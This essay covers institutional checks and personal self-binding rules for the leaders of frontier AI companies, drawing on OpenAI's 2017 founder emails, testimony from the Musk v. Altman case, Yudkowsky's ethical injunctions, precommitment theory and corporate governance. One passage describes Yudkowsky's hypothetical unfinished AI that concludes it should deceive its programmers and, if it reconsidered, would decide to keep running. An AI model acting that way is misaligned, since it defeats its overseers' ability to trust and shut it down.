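# Institutional checks and personal self-binding for leaders who control frontier AI

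## The problem of leaders judging their own claim to power

A few companies, run by a few people, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several of these leaders have said that no one person should control such a technology, but most of them have also had reasons to think that their own control would be safer than a rival's. The two proposed remedies are personal rules that a leader refuses to break even when breaking them seems right, and institutions that can overrule the leader. OpenAI's founders argued over this problem as early as 2017, in messages later made public through a lawsuit between Elon Musk and the company.

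### The founders' messages of 2017

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A month earlier, Altman had written to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would cost billions of dollars to build, and they began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published emails from that negotiation while Musk was suing it, so it may have chosen them to support its case, though the most important letter is also among the court exhibits.

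On 13 September 2017, Musk proposed to Sutskever that the first investors, with Musk holding a supermajority of their shares, would appoint four directors, and that Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would have three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve and probably sixteen members, when his four votes would be a quarter of the total. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join the board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

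That assurance did little to limit Musk's control, which would have ended only with his consent. His appointees would have held four of the seven seats. Under the same email, adding or removing a director needed the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of the seven could stop the board from growing. Musk's appointees could therefore have kept their majority for as long as they liked. The other three directors could also have blocked new members, but doing so would have left that majority in place.

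A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had persuaded them that control mattered a great deal to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive even though he told them he hated the job. They expected him to keep control as the company neared AGI, whatever he intended now. They could always quit, but that did not reassure them, because by then the company would matter more than any individual in it. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, but thought it a bad reason to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They asked for "some other structure" without describing one. But according to notes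 that Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, had sent him in August, the two wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after the first two or three years.

The letter's two signatories were almost as critical of Altman. They credited him with standing up to Musk, but they could not fully trust his judgment because his stated reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it connected with his political goals.

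Musk answered within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018, and the following year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control.

The two sides still disagreed about the offer when they testified in 2026. Musk told the jury that initial control made sense for the person providing almost all the money, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. PBS reported that he repeatedly said his majority stake and his four seats out of seven would have diluted as the company grew. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the co-founders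 asked what would happen to his control at his death, Altman said, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman also said that in his years of working with startups, he had rarely seen leaders give up power over a company that was succeeding, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. These are two rivals' recollections from almost nine years later, and nobody can know what Musk would have done with a majority. The emails do establish that he asked for one and that his only written assurance that he would give it up was a forecast.

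### Rationalization and lying

Self-serving rationalization is sincere reasoning that reaches the conclusion that benefits the reasoner. It differs from lying in that the person believes the reason they give, rather than knowingly hiding the real one.

In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman also examined their own conduct. They wrote that they had been ready to let Musk have lasting power over AGI, and had realized only afterwards how much the prospect of a financial return in two or three years was driving their decisions. They said this was why they had not pressed him about control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They also admitted keeping quiet about concerns they knew they had, because they feared losing their partners.

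Brockman's private journal from that November is about lying in the everyday sense. He wrote that he and Sutskever could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned to a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers quoted the line as evidence of deceit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the surrounding text and argued that Brockman was explaining why he would not make the promise. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that the judge thought the entries were open to several readings, some perhaps innocuous and one supportive of fraud. The court dismissed the suit in May 2026 because it was filed too late, so it never had to choose between those readings.

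Investigators can catch a liar by finding the true reason in a journal or an email. This method fails with a rationalizer, who believes the reasons they give and would answer every question candidly. Asking them to search their conscience relies on the same judgment that went wrong.

A conclusion that suits a leader can still be true. Musk insisted that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, which suited his proposal to merge it into Tesla, and he was right about the amount. He also told the jury that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as large a stake as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Each side could plausibly accuse the other of self-interest, but that could not settle who was right about OpenAI's structure.

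### Why the heads of AI companies are exposed

Very high stakes make it easy for leaders to justify keeping power. Suppose a leader believes that staying in control raises the chance of a good outcome for humanity by some amount *p*, that the outcome has value *V*, and that keeping control means breaking a promise or removing a check, which does harm *C*. By this reasoning, the leader should keep control whenever *pV* is greater than *C*. If *V* is the whole human future, almost any positive *p* is enough. The decision then depends on *p*, the leader's own estimate of how much better they are than whoever would replace them. If the true value of *p* is negative, keeping control makes a good outcome less likely, and the expected loss is enormous because *V* is. A leader can make this mistake without being dishonest at any step. The negotiation that Sutskever and Brockman called potentially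 the highest-stakes conversation the world had seen invited this kind of reasoning.

Rivals make *p* positive. In 2017 the rival was DeepMind, and sometimes China. In July of that year, Musk forwarded an article on Beijing's AI plans and commented that it was perhaps another reason to change course. In a race, a leader can nearly always name someone worse, and so has an answer to most objections.

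Secrecy leaves fewer people able to object to a leader's claim to power. Frontier companies guard their research from competitors, which also keeps outsiders from testing a leader's account of the risks. The "Honest Thoughts" letter became public through a lawsuit, seven years after it was written.

Leaders can also stand to gain private wealth. In a 2017 journal entry that Tom's Hardware quoted, Brockman asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick and, almost immediately afterward, what would take him to a billion dollars. In 2026, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Private stakes can also be non-financial, such as Altman's attachment to a title, which troubled Sutskever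 and Brockman.

### Amodei on companies as holders of power

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei ranks who might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states with large data centers, and then AI companies, which he concedes is awkward for someone in his position to write. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his reasons for including the companies: they control the data centers, train the models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI autocracy would need would be illegal for them to build, or at least very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash"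 its customers. Axios also reported his warning that so much money and power will tempt AI leaders to play down risks and hide alarming test results.

Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which focuses on protecting shareholders and preventing fraud, is adequate for AI companies. He wants outsiders to watch these companies carefully. He also sees value in companies publicly committing, perhaps as part of their governance, not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda for themselves. The following month, he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

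An executive who calls his own industry dangerous is speaking against his interest and deserves some credit for it, but the warning is weak evidence of what he would do under pressure. Musk told his co-founders in 2017 that he did not want to control the final AGI. Altman testified in 2026 that no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. The two leaders agree on this principle, but that did not prevent their quarrel in 2017.

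### Two remedies

The first remedy is an ethical injunction, a rule that leaders hold themselves to even when they conclude that breaking it would do good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has defended such rules on the ground that the reasoning behind that conclusion may itself be corrupt. An ethical injunction is one form of self-binding, which covers any limit that people place on their own later choices, including public pledges. Self-binding becomes precommitment when an outside device penalizes breaking the limit or makes it impossible. Musk said that his control would change quickly, but that statement did not bind him to anything. The contract that Altman says he refused would have been a precommitment.

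The second remedy is an institutional check, meaning a body or procedure outside the leader's control that can learn of, block or reverse the leader's decisions. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a political economist's essay that starts from the "Honest Thoughts" letter, argues for one. It criticizes the document that Anthropic calls a constitution, which sets out how its AI model Claude should behave and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The economist admires the document's values but argues that it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it. The essay draws a comparison with Frederick the Great of Prussia, a tolerant and well-read king whose successors had no obligation to share his views. As a modest start, the economist proposes an outside board of five to seven members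 that could delay any release by 90 days.

Personal rules and outside bodies each have an obvious weakness where the other is strong. A personal rule can guide a leader who is deciding in private, with no board present, but the leader decides what the rule means and whether it applies. An outside body does not depend on the leader's conscience, but its members may know too little or want the wrong things, and a determined leader may be able to replace them. The choice between the two depends on which one still constrains a capable leader who sincerely believes that the case at hand justifies an exception.

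### The company law involved

In an ordinary company, shareholders vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, and elect a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Whether a leader can lose their job therefore depends first on who elects the directors.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and shareholders can sue if they breach it. In Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporations, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, but look more closely when a director stood to gain personally. This makes the duty better suited to catching self-dealing than honest error. A director who has convinced himself that a bad decision is right will usually be safe from liability if he has no direct financial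 conflict.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose and often choose their own successors, and the main outside enforcer is the state attorney general. A nonprofit may own or control a for-profit company. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the company that builds and sells the models.

That company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Anthropic is. The directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and those suing must generally own at least 2 percent of the shares between them or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. PBC status doesn't determine who picks the directors. In September 2017 Musk had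 a PBC registered for the new OpenAI, but the fight over his four seats continued.

Trustees hold property or powers for the beneficiaries or purpose defined in a trust's founding document. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, have the power to elect a majority of its directors. How much such a trust can restrain a company's leaders depends on who chooses the trustees and who can amend the document.

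Supervoting shares work in the opposite direction, giving their owner far more votes than the owner's economic stake would. If a founder holds 10 percent of a company's shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder casts 100 votes for every 90 cast by the others. The founder can then elect the whole board with a tenth of the equity.

### What the evidence can show

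Arguments from philosophy and political theory can show that a remedy is coherent, and where it would fail if people behaved as the theory assumes. Experiments can test whether people do behave that way, and can isolate a single cause, such as giving one person power over another's payoff. But the subjects are often students playing for small sums, which is far from the situation of a chief executive with billions at stake. The record of older institutions, such as nuclear regulators, covers decades of real danger and pressure, but in industries that changed more slowly than AI.

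The AI companies themselves provide the most relevant cases, but there are few of them. Charters and bylaws show who holds which powers, but not whether those people would use them. The evidence on that is a small number of confrontations, each involving different personalities and with no comparison group. Emails and journals written at the time are better guides to motive than testimony or corporate blog posts produced years later with a lawsuit in mind. These private records mostly become public through lawsuits, so companies that have stayed out of court may look more orderly than they are.

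## The case for personal rules

People usually defend unbreakable moral rules by arguing that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky judges acts by their results, but still thinks people should refuse to seize power even when they have concluded that it would help everyone. He gave his reasons in two October 2008 blog posts, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* and *Ethical Injunctions*.

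### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument starts from the premise that ancestors who sincerely believed they would rule better than the current chiefs, and who then used power for their own benefit, left more descendants, so people today have inherited both tendencies. If so, feeling that one ought to take power is poor evidence that one should, because people would often feel this way whether or not their rule would benefit anyone else.

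Yudkowsky compares the brain to "corrupted hardware" whose outputs look to its owner like plain facts about the world. He therefore worded his rule as "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He thought that if the rule only covered cases where seizing power *seems* to help, people would answer that in their case it really would. So anyone who knows about the bias should decide in advance to refuse, and still refuse if a calculation favors going ahead.

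The evolutionary premise is the weakest part of the argument, and Yudkowsky offers little support for it beyond its plausibility. But the argument depends only on the bias existing, whatever its origin.

Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism "one meta-level up" because people who think the end justifies the means tend to bring about bad ends, so anyone who cares about ends should not think that way. The rule therefore suits only minds with this bias. He would not impose it on a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates. He says that creatures that overestimated the harm their own gains do to others would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. The case for restraint thus depends on the direction of a leader's bias, and an executive who gives way too easily would not benefit from it.

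*Ethical Injunctions* introduces the idea with the example of an unfinished AI system. If the system concludes that it should deceive its programmers, the most likely explanation is a fault in its goals, so the programmers might want a rule that shuts it down whenever it reaches that conclusion. The shutdown has to be automatic, because a system that reconsidered would do so with the same faulty goals and would probably decide to keep running. Yudkowsky's human equivalent is a rule never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake.

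He adds a reason that applies to unselfish people too. Some kinds of action occasionally end in disaster in ways that the person deciding never considered, so even an unbiased calculation will underestimate their risk. Lying for a good cause is one of his examples, since the liar must keep hiding any fact that could expose the lie.

Yudkowsky (2001) had reached the central idea seven years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for designing safe AI. He defined an ethical injunction as a rule with no conditions for breaking it, because a mistaken violation is more probable than a correct one. He argued that people who think the end justifies the means are far from always right, and he was equally doubtful of people who think they are a special case. He also opposed exceptions because, in his view, a commitment loses at least half its psychological strength as soon as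 a person can picture the circumstances that would cancel it.

### A worked example

Suppose that on 100 occasions a leader feels sure that taking more power is right, and that it is right on 5 of them. Taking power does 10 units of good when it is right and 2 units of harm when it is wrong. Acting on the feeling every time does 50 units of good and 190 of harm, for a net loss of 140, while always refusing has a net effect of zero.

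More generally, let *q* be the share of these occasions on which the leader is right, *G* the gain from a right case and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Acting on the feeling is better than following the rule only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). With these numbers the threshold is 2/12, so the rule is better unless the leader is right in more than one case in six.

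Even a leader with good judgment could be right only 5 percent of the time when they feel justified in taking more power. Suppose a leader has 1,000 opportunities to take more power, and only 5 are right. The leader recognizes all 5 and turns down 900 of the other 995. The remaining 95 mistakes are an error rate of less than 10 percent, but they outnumber the right cases by 19 to 1. Acting on the feeling would be better than following the rule only if the leader made fewer than 25 such mistakes, an error rate of about 2.5 percent. When good reasons to take power are rare, even a modest bias makes the rule the better policy.

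The result also depends on the stakes. If a right exception gains 1,000 units and a wrong one still loses 2, the threshold falls to about 0.2 percent, and a leader who is right 5 percent of the time should go ahead. A leader who thinks the whole human future is at stake may reason this way, but wrongly taking control could do harm on the same scale. If *G* and *L* are equal, the threshold rises to one half, however large they are. High stakes favor an exception only if the leader counts an enormous benefit from being right and a small harm from being wrong.

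### Who estimates the share

The weak point is that the leader estimates *q*, using the same judgment the rule is supposed to guard against. If the leader puts the share at 20 percent instead of 5, 100 occasions appear to yield 200 units of good and 160 of harm, so breaking the rule looks worthwhile. To arrive at the higher estimate, the leader only has to believe they are more careful than the people who went wrong before them.

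In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky anticipated the suggestion that a person who knows about the bias could correct for it and redo the calculation. He replied, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" That is a fair answer, but the same doubt applies to the reasoning behind the rule, so a leader who cannot trust an estimate of 20 percent also needs some reason to trust an estimate of 5 percent.

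One reason is that the bias favors the leader's own interests, so a leader who benefits from a high estimate should be more suspicious of it than of a low one. Yudkowsky says that the people he has seen reconsidering their ethics always wanted to loosen them. This is only his impression, but it is what self-serving rationalization would produce.

Adopting a rule early can also help. Yudkowsky warns against waiting until you are really tempted before working out whether you are smarter than your ethics. A founder who adopts a rule before there is a company to control has less to gain from a convenient answer, but it is years too late for the people who run frontier AI companies to do this. They could still base *q* on other people's records rather than on their own sense of themselves. Yudkowsky appeals to history but doesn't count cases, and anyone who did would have to decide which ones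 resemble an AI company. Revolutionaries who promised to give up power and founders who kept control of a successful business might give very different values of *q*. Leaders therefore have good reason to distrust their own estimate, but they can't get the true value from this argument.

### How precommitment differs from a bare rule

Yudkowsky's imagined AI system shuts down without another chance to think. People have no such mechanism, so anyone who wants one has to rely on something outside their own mind. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, and Thomas Schelling, an American economist and Nobel laureate, developed much of the theory of how to do this.

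Elster took his model case from Homer and named his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* after it. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them beforehand to add more rope if he begs them to let him go. For Elster, binding oneself means doing something now that makes a particular later choice more likely. It has to work through some process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count. Schelling opened *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) with the same passage.

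Schelling came to the subject through bargaining, where you limit your own choices to change what someone else expects. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, retells his example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. He then only has to show the seller the bet. By the 1970s Schelling was applying the same tactics to people who struggle to control themselves.

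Schelling writes in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) that people who try to bind themselves act as if two selves took turns in command. The self that wants to stop smoking knows that the other will want a cigarette after dinner, so it keeps none in the house. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), he notes that the wayward self needs only occasional control to ruin the other's plans. This is a serious problem for a leader's rule about power, because in a single lapse the leader may remove the people who could have reversed it.

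American law gives these people little help. In the same 1982 lecture, Schelling pointed out that a legally binding promise has to be made to somebody else, who can then enforce it or release the promiser from it. People who make promises only to themselves can release themselves whenever they like. You can't legally bind the managers of a weight-loss resort to keep you when you ask to leave, but if you enlist in the army, it will hold you to your contract because it has its own interest in keeping you.

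A bare ethical injunction is a promise that nobody can enforce. To turn it into a precommitment, a leader has to give someone else both the power to enforce it and a reason to do so. The contract that Altman says Musk refused to sign would have given Musk's co-founders both.

The leader's problem is also harder than the smoker's. A smoker who is trying to quit expects the craving and doesn't mistake it for new information. A leader who rationalizes breaking a rule thinks they have learned something since making it, such as that a rival is closer or the board less competent than it seemed. Sometimes the later self really is better informed. Schelling reports Elster's suggestion for deciding which self to side with, which is to treat as authentic the one that plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, since typically only one does. This works well enough for smoking, but people who want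 power plan ahead too. For example, Musk's 2017 terms for OpenAI included a clause that would have let his appointees keep their majority indefinitely.

Outside devices use up resources and only partly produce the conduct that people want from them. For this reason, McClennen's *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* calls precommitment a second-best solution. On this view, people who can treat a rule as a real constraint on their choices would do better with the rule alone.

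### Objections to relying on a rule

The person who keeps a personal rule also decides what it means, so a leader can reinterpret the rule without ever having to argue for breaking it. Yudkowsky's wording forbids *cheating* to seize power. A chief executive who changes the bylaws through a lawful vote can sincerely deny having cheated, and one who already has control can say that keeping it is not seizing it. Schelling's *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984) recommends rules with bright lines and clear definitions, and adds, "Permit no exceptions." *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions*, a column about his work, explains that such rules are harder to evade through clever reinterpretation. "I will never hold enough votes to block my own dismissal" leaves much less room for this than "I will never seize power," although a leader could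 obey it and still run the company through loyal directors.

Power can also grow in steps too small for any rule to specify. Suppose a founder with 21 percent of the votes gains 3 percentage points in each of ten funding rounds. The founder ends with 51 percent, though no single round looked like a seizure of power. Yudkowsky's 2001 text discusses a dieter who decides to eat a 50-calorie cookie "just once", then realizes that the same decision will keep coming up. The dieter has to judge the whole habit, which may add up to 5,000 calories. A leader can likewise limit the total. A ceiling of one-third of the votes would stop this founder at the fifth round. But much of a leader's power is hard to count, because it depends on things like who hears about test results first or how many senior staff owe the leader their jobs.

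A personal rule can't influence other people unless they know about it. Schelling's house buyer gains nothing from the bet unless the seller knows about it, and rivals racing to build AGI will not slow down because of a promise they have never heard. Colleagues can't rely on such a promise either. When Musk said he had no wish to control AGI, his co-founders couldn't tell whether he was firmly resolved or might soon change his mind. Leaders can put their reputations at risk by publishing their rules, as several AI companies have done. Experiments on oaths and pledges also test whether promising changes behavior. Publication helps most with rules about visible acts, such as selling shares or releasing a model, because outsiders can't see whether a leader was fully honest in a private briefing.

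Finally, a rule without exceptions will forbid some acts that are right. The worked example already includes this loss, since the leader who always refuses gives up 50 units of good to avoid 190 units of harm. Refusing is better on average, but it may be hard to accept in a particular case. *Ethical Injunctions* describes such a case from the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry that was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. A watchman discovered them, and let them stay when they said they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. This comes very close to what Yudkowsky's sample rule about murder forbids, yet Yudkowsky could not "say a word against it", even though he thought Germany would very likely have failed to build a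 bomb anyway.

Haukelid gained no power by sinking the ferry, so the bias behind Yudkowsky's argument gave him no special reason to distrust his own judgment. His case is therefore a better objection to a general ban on doing harm for good ends than to a narrow rule against taking power. Still, Yudkowsky ended the essay unsure whether he could endorse injunctions that bind in every possible state of knowledge, which is in tension with his earlier claim that a visible exception makes a commitment much weaker. A leader has to choose between a strict rule that will sometimes be wrong and a rule with an exception that the leader could rationalize using. For decisions about the leader's own power, the strict rule seems less risky.

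### What a personal rule can do that a board cannot

A personal rule takes effect immediately, while a board has to learn of a decision, meet and vote. By then, an executive may have signed the contract or dismissed the person who objected. A leader who has already ruled out certain acts can reject them as soon as they come to mind, without first finding a better plan.

When applying a personal rule, a leader can also use information that no one else has. A board sees the proposals that reach it, but the leader knows which ones were never made, what the first draft of a memo said and why a worrying result is missing from the summary. If OpenAI is right about Brockman's 2017 journal, a rule against lying kept him from making Musk a false promise when no director could have known there was anything to prevent.

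This suggests that leaders should aim some of their personal rules at protecting whatever outside checks exist. For example, a chief executive could resolve never to mislead the people with the authority to stop them, and never to remove one of those people for using that authority. Both rules are fairly clear, and neither requires the leader to estimate how much better they are than a rival. A board would have trouble enforcing the first rule on its own, because directors don't know when they have been successfully misled.

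## The case for outside checks, and who checks the checkers

A leader who follows a personal rule also decides whether they have broken it. In 1610, the English Chief Justice Edward Coke objected to a similar arrangement in a case about a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine and imprison doctors who practiced without its license. The college's officers, he complained, were judges, ministers and parties at once. He relied on the Roman law maxim that no one should be judge in their own case, which is where the argument for institutional checks usually starts.

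### Designing for fallible people

In *Federalist 10*, one of the 1787–88 essays arguing for the new American constitution, James Madison applied to politics the maxim that no one should judge his own case. He wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity." Madison was surer of the bias than of the corruption, so his argument covers people who sincerely believe their own rationalizations as well as dishonest ones. He thought it applied even more strongly to groups, which is a problem for anyone who expects a board to judge more wisely than a chief executive.

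In *The Federalist No. 51*, Madison proposed giving the officials in each branch of government the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. He still hoped that voters would choose wise representatives, but he didn't want the system to depend on it.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) give two usual reasons for designing institutions this way. The first is that people without constraints behave like knaves, and the second is that harm grows faster than misconduct, so a design that suits the average person is too weak. Suppose harm equals the square of the power a leader wrongly takes. If nine leaders take 1 unit each and a tenth takes 10, they do 109 units of harm in total. Ten leaders who each took the average amount, 1.9 units, would do only about 36. The second reason doesn't require a low opinion of any particular chief executive.

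Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth, because American law routinely breaks it. Many legislators set their own salaries, and each Supreme Court justice rules on requests that they withdraw from a case. Sometimes no impartial judge exists, and sometimes an impartial one would know too little or have too little reason to act. The case for an outside check on an AI executive therefore has to show both that the executive is judging their own case and that somebody else would judge it better.

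### Why an overseer knows less

Economists call a person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want a different outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

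In their model, an executive investigates projects and recommends one, while the board decides how much effort to put into informing itself. If the board learns enough, it picks the project it prefers. Otherwise it approves the recommendation, because its interests partly overlap with the executive's and a guess might turn out worse. If the board is informed with probability *E* and the executive with probability *e*, the executive has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. With *E* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.9, the executive gets their way 72 percent of the time, even though the board could legally overrule them every time.

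When an executive abuses power, the executive's interests and the board's do not overlap, but a poorly informed board can't tell which recommendations are abuses. Aghion and Tirole add that the executive gains real authority when the board has too much to supervise, when a decision is urgent or when several superiors share the oversight. They note that directors who get involved only once the documents are finished usually have to rubber-stamp them.

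Adding independent directors may not solve this problem. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a chief executive who gets better advice by sharing information with the board, but also gives it what it needs to overrule him. Independent boards monitor him more closely, so he tells them less, and he tells a very independent board nothing new about the company. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board, or with two boards, one to advise and one to monitor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a related model in which an aggressive board has stronger reasons to seek information itself, while a friendly one communicates better with the chief executive. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that an independent board needs its own sources of information, such as staff who report to it directly.

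### The five conditions

Madison dismissed mere written limits on power as "parchment barriers." Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, finds two conditions in Madison's work for making such limits effective. The people with the power to enforce a limit must want to enforce it, and the arrangement that gives them this power must survive its opponents. These conditions correspond to motive and durability in the table below. The table's other three conditions are information, independence and the legal authority to act.

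| Condition | What the check needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It learns of the decision in time and understands it | The leader controls the reports, or sends them too late |
| Independence | Its members can reach a view the leader dislikes | The leader picks them, pays them or supplies all their arguments |
| Authority | It can legally block or reverse the decision, or remove the leader | It can only advise, or its powers don't cover this decision |
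| Motive to act | Its members would rather act than stay quiet | Acting means a public fight, while silence costs them nothing |
| Durability | Its decision, and the body itself, survive the response | Investors or staff force a reversal, or the leader replaces the members |

Outsiders can usually check a board's authority by reading the company's charter. They have much more trouble checking the other things a board needs to be effective, so a company can look well governed on paper while its board stops very little.

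Suppose a board has all the legal authority it needs, and its chief executive abuses power 100 times. The board learns of 60 of these abuses. It judges 70 percent of those independently, leaving 42, and chooses to act on half, leaving 21. Its decisions hold 30 percent of the time, so it stops about six of the original 100. These numbers are invented, but none is absurdly low. Even the 30 percent figure has some basis, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and could not make the decision hold.

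If this board learned of 90 percent of abuses instead of 60, it would still stop only 9 percent. If it did everything else perfectly, but its decisions held no more often than they do now, it would stop 30 percent. A board with four equally strong links would need each to succeed with a probability of 0.84 to stop half of all abuses. The links also affect one another. New directors might raise independence from 0.7 to 0.9, but if the chief executive responded by telling them less, and information fell from 0.6 to 0.45, the board would stop slightly fewer abuses than before.

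The chain leaves out abuses that a leader never attempts for fear of the board. But a 6 percent chance of failure is a weak deterrent. If a leader gains 1 unit from a successful abuse, they must stand to lose about 15 units from a failed one before the attempt stops being worthwhile. Even then, a leader who is rationalizing may not be deterred, because they don't think they are doing anything the board should object to.

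### The regress of guardians

If leaders need oversight because people are fallible, so do their overseers. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), traces this problem to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who joked that setting guards over wives was pointless because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought newspaper reports showed otherwise, but he didn't accept that the endless need for more guards made enforcement hopeless.

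One of his answers is that voters can be the final overseers. They are numerous, they suffer from bad government, and they can throw out an official who fails to supervise subordinates. Voters don't elect the board of an AI company, but those in Delaware and California elect the attorneys general who supervise nonprofits there.

Another answer is to arrange the guards in a circle, so that guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. This avoids the need for an infinite supply of guards, but it fails if the guards collude or if the person they are meant to restrain is part of the circle. For example, a founder with supervoting shares elects, and so controls, the directors who supervise the founder.

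Self-interested overseers can sometimes be effective. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting. He thought it reasonable to believe that those officials acted out of self-interest, since the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. An overseer of an AI company would need a comparable reward for catching a problem.

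Finally, Hurwicz believed that a few rare people, whom he called "intervenors," enforce rules because they think it right. Chafetz similarly argues, in a response to Levinson, that people accept constitutional limits partly because they feel morally obliged to. Institutional checks therefore depend on conscience too, but on the conscience of people who usually gain less than the leader does from letting the decision through. That seems safer than relying on the leader's conscience alone.

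### Capture, delay and biased overseers

An overseer can also come to serve the person it oversees. When Vermeule was writing in 2012, American presidents could dismiss members of "independent" agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board only for cause. Yet he cited evidence that presidents typically controlled policy at these agencies by the end of their first term, partly through appointments. Politicians can also remove an overseer openly, as in 2011, when Arizona's governor and state senate fired the chair of an independent commission on electoral districts, whom the governor accused of favoring Democrats. Vermeule thinks such open confrontations are rare because the threat of one is usually enough. So if a board has never clashed with its chief executive, the chief executive may be good, or the board may be afraid of retaliation.

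It takes time for a leader to capture an oversight body through appointments, and the body's designers can slow this by staggering members' terms or by having someone other than the leader appoint them. This delays capture by a few years, during which a frontier AI company may release several generations of models.

Checks also slow decisions. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's sole power to pardon traitors by arguing that a timely pardon might end a rebellion, while convening the legislature could waste the chance: "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." A chief executive responding to a cyberattack could make the same argument. But James Wilson had already pointed out at the constitutional convention that Congress could impeach a president who used pardons to protect his own treason. Vermeule calls this a substitute protection, because the president can act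 at once and can still be held accountable afterward.

This works for decisions that a company can undo, such as offering a model through its own servers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. For irreversible steps like this, a compulsory wait makes more sense, such as the 90 days that *The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes. Claims of urgency also deserve some suspicion, since the leader often controls when the board first hears of a problem.

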